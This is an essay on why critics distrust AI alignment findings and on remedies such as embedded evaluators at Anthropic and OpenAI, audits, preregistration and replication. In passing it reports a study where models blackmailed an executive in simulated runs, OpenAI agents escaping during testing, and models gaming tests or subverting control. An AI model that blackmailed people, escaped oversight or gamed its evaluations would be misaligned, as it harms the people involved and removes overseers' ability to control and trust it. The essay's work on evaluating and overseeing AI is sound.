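Critics might find alignment research more believable if scholars they already trusted helped produce it. That seldom happens, because academic work on AI's dangers has split into two fields. AI safety researchers, whose work includes alignment, study how to keep capable systems under control. AI ethics researchers, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, study accountability and present harms such as discrimination.

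Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the two fields using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers and authors by their use of terms typical of each field, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The links between the fields depended heavily on a small group of authors, with the best-connected 1% appearing on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other.

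The second figure is less striking than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 53% of the chains, because a few prolific people connect most scientific networks. The separation is also incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat each other's field. It distinguishes four approaches. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, it ignores the other's arguments. In compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share conferences and projects but avoid their disagreements. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. Of 3,555 papers, 95.4% were disengaged and 32 were confrontational.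 Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. A language model classified the papers, and its first judgments agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, so the counts for the rare categories are rough. The study also left out social media, where much of the hostility is.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five shared problems. The largest is what an evaluation can and cannot prove. In both fields, about three-quarters of the papers that engaged across the divide discussed it. Technology critics ask whether software meant to judge job applicants by their facial expressions measures anything about their suitability. Safety researchers have asked the same kind of question about their own tools, and found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". Similarly, the 96% rate in the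 blackmail study might measure a drive for self-preservation or a habit of continuing dramatic stories. If people from both fields agreed in advance on what such a test had to show, critics could judge the result by a standard they had helped to write.

Another shared problem is that one safeguard can undermine another. For instance, filters meant to reduce toxic language have made models treat marginalized groups worse. A third problem is how to weigh the misuse of open models against the power that closed models give their owners. The open-source developers' dispute with Anthropic is an example of this.

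Nobody has tested whether joint work of this kind makes critics more likely to believe alignment findings. Co-authorship might instead reduce the ethics researchers' credibility if their readers decided that the companies had recruited them. A suspicious reader will notice that Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds a post at Google DeepMind as well as at a university.

### Human-like language

Critics object that researchers describe software as if it had a mind. Verbs such as "scheme", "want" and "lie" are common in alignment findings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, warns that wording that presents AI as an agent may affect how much people trust it and whom institutions hold responsible.

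In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how much human-like wording affects people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned American adults to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human-like or plain language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles warning of AI's dangers. Before and after reading, the 815 people included in the analysis answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

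When the results for the two technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 measures favored the conclusion that wording made little or no difference, and the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, which Bender helped to run, also found that human-like descriptions did not affect trust in an AI system. For language models alone, however, the results were inconclusive on the measures closest to alignment, which were loss of control and the AI's own responsibility.

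Readers of the warning articles came to see AI's effect on society less favorably and lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. That loss of confidence matters for companies that publish alignment findings, because those findings are test results. A frightening presentation could leave readers more worried and less inclined to think that anyone can measure the problem.

The texts in the main comparison were neutral explainers, and none described a model sabotaging its work. The researchers didn't ask whether readers believed the texts or suspected a sales pitch. So the experiment gives some reason to doubt that human-like wording misleads the public much, at least after one reading, but it doesn't show whether plainer wording would make a critic take an alignment finding more seriously.

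### Who delivers the warning

The closest thing to a test of messengers comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal Americans. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. The firm reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of future risks no longer struck people as fearmongering.

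This suggests that an incident persuades people more than an executive's authority does, which is plausible, since the executives sell the product. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, had no control group and gives no figures. It also compared a messenger with an event, so the result doesn't show whether people would have found the attack as convincing if OpenAI had been the only source for it.

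In Bryson Gillette's survey, university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. People with the least knowledge of what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers about as much as they trusted academics. However, people who say in a poll that they trust a profession may still not believe an unwelcome result from one of its members.

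Facts can persuade people even when they know the speaker wants to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports on experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories they believed with an AI chatbot. The conversations reduced belief by about 9 points even when the researchers had told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than without the notice. The effect depended on letting the AI use facts and counterarguments. Suspicion of an AI company differs because it is often reasonable, outsiders cannot check many of the company's facts, and the company, unlike the chatbot, has a financial interest in being believed. The result still gives some reason to put more effort into evidence than into disguising who is speaking.

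No published experiment appears to have shown technology critics, union members or open-source developers the same alignment finding while varying who reports it. Researchers could attribute one finding at random to an executive, a company scientist, an academic, a former employee or a union officer, then ask readers whether they believe it and why they think the messenger published it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 40% to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 people per messenger, or nearly 2,000 in each community.

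Until someone does this, the case for any particular messenger rests on analogy. Physicians trusted company-funded trials less than publicly funded ones with the same methods, so an academic would probably have an advantage over a company scientist. A former employee who gave up money is harder to accuse of salesmanship. Randi Weingarten, who now wants a pause on the riskiest systems, has cited warnings from company insiders. A union officer might reach members who would ignore an academic or a former employee, but would be less able to answer questions about the experiment.

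### Choices for people who publish findings

Researchers and companies can already change how they present a result. The evidence for doing so is uneven:

| Choice | Objection it answers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Put test conditions and base rates first | The scenario was artificial | Reasoned only |
| Publish null results | Researchers report only what alarms people | Reasoned only |
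| Separate the result from forecasts and policy demands | The finding is lobbying | Mostly reasoned, with a hint from focus groups |
| Name a present harm with the same mechanism | The finding is a distraction | Tests of which messages the public prefers, none of belief in findings |
| Describe behavior without human motives | The wording exaggerates the machine | Tested on the public, with little or no effect |

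The first choice would have helped with the blackmail study. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It* criticizes television coverage for leading many viewers to think the behavior had occurred naturally, when skilled researchers had "pushed an AI system into a corner". Anthropic could have opened with: "In a simulated company where we had removed the model's other ways of protecting its goal, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. It attempted blackmail in none of 100 runs without a threat or a conflict of goals." The next sentence should state how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, or admit that nobody knows. Reporters can still cut these sentences, but readers who see the conditions at the start have less reason to feel tricked later.

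Publishing null results could make alarming ones more informative. An alarming report raised the distrustful reader's belief in a danger only from 10% to 11%. Suppose the company publishes every test it runs, and this reader concludes from the record that harmless models produce alarming reports only 30% of the time, not 80%. The same report would then raise the reader's belief from 10% to 25%. For this to work, the researchers should list their scenarios before running them, because a company can also choose which reassuring results to show.

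If researchers publish a result separately from a policy demand, readers can accept one without the other. An open-source developer who expects a paper to end with a call for licensing has a reason to resist the paper from the first page. Researchers could publish the experiment alone, put any forecast in a signed statement of opinion, and argue for any proposed laws in a third document. The proposals may win support even without the forecast, since participants in the first round of Engagious' focus groups supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Critics could still suspect coordination if all three documents appeared in the same week.

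The public responds more readily to present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers want to mobilize the public. Their test measured which messages people preferred, and people may still have believed the ones they found least compelling. The test took place in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. Hoes and Gilardi had found that warnings of catastrophe don't reduce concern about present harms, so mentioning both should not force readers to choose between them.

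The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give a better reason than popularity for mentioning both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they argue that work on bias, privacy and misinformation is continuous with work on catastrophic risks, because all of it aims to prevent harm from AI. For example, a model that raises its test score by cheating resembles a social media feed that raises engagement by upsetting its users. Both systems improve the number their makers chose at the expense of what people wanted.

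The comparison helps only if the mechanism is the same in both cases. Citing unauthorized videos of actors in a paper about disobedient coding agents would look like appropriating the actors' grievance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of this in describing researchers who invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

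## Independent access, audits and other institutional changes

Even when a company words a finding carefully, readers depend on its account of its own models. Since September 2026, the largest AI companies have started letting outsiders check parts of that account. A skeptic's trust in the result should depend on who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, what it may see, who can block or redact its report, and whether anyone else can repeat the work.

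Some of this checking has to happen inside the companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They also cannot show whether a company monitors every copy of a model that its staff use. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants embedded evaluators with the employee-like access that Anthropic promised in September.

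### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

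Anthropic soon used these redaction rights on a METR study, published on November 5, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

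An outside review can be published without redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A company can discuss a model's misconduct without revealing how it trains models, but it is harder to publish details of how fast its research is going. Self-improvement, the subject that now worries Dario Amodei most, will therefore probably have the least published evidence.

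METR's access also revealed an estimate that outsiders could not have found. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just short of doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

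If Anthropic were exaggerating danger for publicity, its private documents should be calmer than its public ones. In this case, the public version was more reassuring. Anthropic had a reason to sound reassuring, since a company that admits crossing its own threshold invites demands that it act. One sentence in one report doesn't establish a pattern, but evaluators could compare the private and public versions of every major warning. That would be a better test of whether the warnings are hype than most of the evidence now available.

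### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

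The access is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that it is not "employee-like". Its terms are unusually detailed, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
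| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| What may it see? | Internal tools, much as the company's risk assessment teams do | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Who can block or redact? | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
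| Can others repeat the work? | Mostly not, because the data are internal | Partly, for released models |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so the ban could cover a finding about a similar model. That finding might then reach only the company and the safety committee of its foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full report.

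Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar Apollo from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may also announce that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule keeps office rumor out of a scientific report, but it leaves OpenAI in charge of the evidence it might most want to suppress, soon after it fired a researcher who says it was for how he talked to METR.

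If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. By December 4 the restrictions had become a practical problem, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that they may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

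### Friends, funders and shared beliefs

Many technology critics will question whether these evaluators are outsiders. In September SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a detailed case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR shares a research center with some AI company staff and acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as payment. It also grew out of an organization funded by Open Philanthropy, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's former chief, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

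Gyges also doubts that an organization with about 35 employees could monitor one with thousands, and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic's comparison with the resident examiners inside large banks invites the second criticism, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Even bank examiners miss a great deal. In 2012 about 110 of them worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the New York Times reported, but none was based in the office whose traders lost more than $6 billion that year.

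METR can partly answer doubts about its independence. It lists a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and bars donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has also criticized Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

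METR agreed with the report's conclusion, and it also shares Anthropic's more basic view that humanity could lose control of AI, which underlies METR's stated mission. A critic who thinks the whole AI safety community overestimates the danger will learn little from one part of it checking another, however honest both are and whoever pays. Conflict-of-interest rules can't fix that, but adding an evaluator who starts from the opposite view might. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for instance, asked Anthropic for the error rate of its Mythos findings, which turned out to be the right number to ask for. If Khlaaf and METR examined the same records and agreed, readers who distrust either of them would have a reason to take the conclusion seriously.

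Anthropic's other choices only partly achieve this. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which shares neither Anthropic's history nor its commercial interests. But it also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps large companies adopt Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture's income from Claude is presumably a small part of its business, but American law restricts this type of tie for financial auditors.

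### Pledges, laws and government testers

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment implements a voluntary accord they signed in September. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to cover arrangements they already have. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling the accord.

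The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go further because a company can't cancel a legal duty when it dislikes the results. This addresses Gyges's complaint about authority. A duty to have an audit still leaves questions open, such as whether the company may pick an agreeable auditor and how much of the report the public will see.

No one has settled what an auditor of AI companies should check. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "auditing" premature for loss of control, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would undermine human oversight. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra gives this warning even though her employer, METR, would benefit from more auditing. Until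 methods improve, an auditor can still confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately, which would catch a miscounted survey or a public summary milder than the private one.

Taxpayers rather than AI companies fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests of Mythos helped to separate what was new about the model from what was exaggerated. But governments have their own interests. The American administration has fought Anthropic over military use and wants the country's AI industry to stay ahead of China's, so a federal agency's test could look like punishment to some readers and promotion to others. A result would be harder to dismiss if institutes in two different countries reached it.

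### What happens when the audited firm pays

The history of credit ratings shows why it matters who pays the evaluator. Rating agencies once earned their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match. The same business model later contributed to the financial crisis. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the American commission that investigated the crisis.

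Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

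The parallel with AI is imperfect because a pollution auditor can measure emissions with an instrument and compare them with a legal limit. Bond issuers and factories wanted reassuring reports, and an AI company facing a mandatory audit will usually want one too. But if the critics are right that alarm is good for business, an auditor who depends on the company might exaggerate the risks instead. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees would reduce the pressure in either case.

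A small levy could pay for many evaluators. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on that company alone would raise $67 million a year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year in salary and equipment, this would pay for about 134, almost four times METR's present staff. The levy could exempt small developers, for whom the fixed cost of an audit is a much greater burden. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding. Critics will be able to check whether the proposal lets companies keep choosing their own evaluators.

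### Registering tests in advance

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can be misled if it sees only the experiments that worked. Medicine has tried to solve this by making researchers declare a trial's main outcome before they begin. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, when such declarations became standard, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. Some of the drop may be because ordinary care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help.

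Some psychology journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones.

In alignment research, registration would make it harder to publish only the alarming scenarios or only the perfect scores. Researchers often find a failure by adjusting a scenario until something odd happens, so they would still need room to explore before registering. They could then register the final scenario, the models and the number of runs, and report the results of a fresh set of runs, whatever they are.

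Registration works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. They sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. Embedded evaluators such as METR could make the same comparison for AI companies. A company might refuse to publish its list of planned experiments for fear of helping rivals, but METR could read the list and report how many of the experiments were never published.

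### What repeating an experiment can prove

Open-source developers tend to trust what they can run. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators need suitable expertise and consistent methods as well as access, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. EconoTimes reports that she also warned that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one in an agent if the software around it is better. Published prompts alone would therefore not be enough to reproduce a result about agents.

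METR's record shows how much open weights help independent evaluation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. The developers took part in 12. METR produced the other three without them, all on Chinese models with downloadable weights. In those three cases, no company could choose the evaluator or redact the report.

Anthropic published the code for the blackmail experiment, and one of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, has open weights, so outsiders can rerun that part of the experiment. DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed the executive in 79 of 100 runs. Allowing for chance, another 100 runs should usually produce between about 68 and 90 cases of blackmail. A result of 30 would suggest a mistake or a hidden difference in the setup, while a result of 75 would make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the number. Outsiders can repeat the test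 on a hosted model only as long as the company keeps offering that version.

Once a test is published, developers can train later models on it, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little. A sensible compromise would be to publish each set of scenarios when it is no longer needed, while an outside evaluator keeps a fresh set that no developer has seen.

Repeating the blackmail experiment can show how models behave in the Summit Bridge scenario, but not how many real tasks resemble it. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, makes a similar distinction when it describes its own tests as "simulated settings — rather than ordinary use cases". A programmer who finds the scenario absurd can therefore reproduce the result exactly and still hold that view without contradiction.

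Varying the scenario helps more. If models misbehave whether the executive is having an affair or merely cutting a budget, and also when they have an honest way out, the behavior depends less on a contrived plot. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from ordinary use, which evaluators can study with access inside a company but not with published code. One claim Apollo plans to assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert control during internal use. If evaluators read a random sample of 10,000 internal tasks and found no such attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 cases in ten million tasks. That estimate also assumes that the evaluators would recognize an attempt. Even so, a skeptic would learn far more about everyday risk from that sample than from another run of the blackmail test.

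### Employees who speak and workers with a vote

Outside evaluators depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large American corporate frauds came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. Most of the employees who gave their names lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

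California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing safety risks. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients, so the law would not clearly have covered the conversations at issue in OpenAI's dismissals. Legislators could add evaluators who work under an approved agreement that lets them receive confidential information without publishing it. This would probably improve the evidence with fewer resources than any other change here, and Apollo would not have to ask the company which employees it may talk to.

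For unions, the larger gap is that nobody in these arrangements represents workers. No big union appears to have published a view on the evaluator programs, though Randi Weingarten's demand for "independently verified" safeguards implies that company-approved verification would not satisfy the teachers' union. OpenAI's assessors will study deception, training and monitoring, but nobody has asked them to study how the models affect jobs. Yet METR had data on headcount and AI use at Anthropic, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent speedup. A union economist with the same data would have asked how many people the company now needs for the same work.

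Board seats are one way to give workers a voice. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give worker representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards. The results are modest. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that giving workers one third of the seats, rather than half, had little or no effect on wages. Worker representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's board while the company was fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A worker seat on Anthropic's board would also go to the company's own engineers, whose interests differ from those of an actor or a nurse whose employer buys the product.

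Mine inspections in the United States are a closer model, because federal law lets a representative chosen by the miners accompany the government inspector. Alison Morantz found that unionized coal mines had substantially fewer serious injuries and deaths than comparable nonunion mines between 1993 and 2010, although that difference reflects everything a union does, not just the inspections. An audit law could similarly let unions send an expert they choose with the auditors, under the same confidentiality rules. The expert could check how a company tests the products it sells to hospitals, schools and studios, and tell members whether the alarming experiments are relevant to the software at their workplace.
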